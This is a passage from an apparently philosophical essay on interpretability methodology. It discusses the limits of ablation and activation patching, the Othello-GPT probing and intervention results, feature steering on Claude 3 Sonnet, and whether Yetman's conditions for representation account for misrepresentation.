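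An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Suppose a network stores two copies of the information about which language the sentence is in, and a later layer needs only one. Removing either copy alone leaves the output unchanged, although the network uses both. Researchers can discover this by removing both copies at once, if they have found both. Yetman points out that researchers can run a network repeatedly on the same input and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a house that has burned down and usually can't do with a brain.

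A more informative intervention replaces one piece of information with another. Using linear probes, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations carried information about whether each square was the player's own, the opponent's or empty. They then added a vector to the activations at each layer to change how a square was represented, from the opponent's to the player's own or the reverse. The model's move predictions then fitted the altered board.

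Their further work shows that a model may carry the information without needing it for every output. Towards the end of a game, Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. Almost every empty square is then a legal move, so the model can pick one without the details of the board. Averaging results over whole games would hide this change.

Templeton and colleagues tried something similar in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. They used a network that breaks activations down into separate features, and found one that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed this feature at ten times its original activation, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. When they raised a feature for brain science, the model named neuroscience rather than physics as the most interesting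 science.

### States that never occur

Increasing an activation to ten times its original size may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The result then shows what the feature can do, but it is less certain that the feature does the same at normal levels. Smaller interventions can have the same problem. Suppose two units in a translation model always agree, both on for French and both off for English. A later unit gets the language from the first. Another later unit is active only when the two disagree, which happens only if an intervention changes one without the other, and its activity garbles the output.

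In normal use, the second of the two units has no effect on the translation because the two units never disagree. If a researcher switches off the second unit during a French sentence, the resulting disagreement activates a mechanism that is normally inactive, and the output becomes gibberish. This does not show that the network was using the second unit to identify the language, though that would be a natural inference.

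One remedy is to use states that the network produces itself. The researcher could run an English sentence, record the values of both units, and insert them into the run with the French sentence. The two units are now consistent with each other, and the output changes as it would for English. But because both units changed at once, the researcher can no longer tell which of them matters. The inserted values may also still conflict with the rest of the network, which continues to process a French sentence. Replacing more of the state makes it more natural, but the experiment then reveals less about any part of it.

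The Othello experiment is vulnerable to this too, because the altered squares conflict with the moves in the transcript. However, random damage would be unlikely to make the model produce moves that are legal on the exact board the researchers intended. The experiment on monkeys with electrodes in MT gives the same kind of evidence, since the monkeys' answers shifted in a particular direction instead of just getting worse. Yetman accepts either a decline or some other change in the relevant behaviour as a sign of causal role, but a decline is much weaker evidence, as the two units show.

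### What the conditions leave out

Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Shea and Harding connect correct representation with success and incorrect representation with failure. Yetman objects that a correct representation can lead to failure and an incorrect one to success. For example, someone who always reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways.

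These examples show that a mistake in a representation need not lead to a mistake in behaviour, but not that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The second example even depends on the map being wrong about the smaller streets, although the driver never uses that part. The four conditions don't explain what makes the map wrong there, since they require only that it share some mutual information with the city and play a role in the driver's behaviour.

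The same gap appears in Othello-GPT. To say that the model misrepresents the altered square as its own after the intervention, we need a reason to think that the state means "this square is mine" even when the square isn't the player's. The experiment partly supports this interpretation of the state, because later layers respond to it as they would if the square were the player's own.

Intervening on Othello-GPT's internal state doesn't settle whether that state is about a board. The model received only lists of moves, and each list fixes the position of every piece. Without an intervention, the model's internal states therefore share at least as much information with the list as with the board. A state that represented which moves may follow in a transcript would lead the model to the same next move as a state that represented the board. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent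 the world or only features of text.
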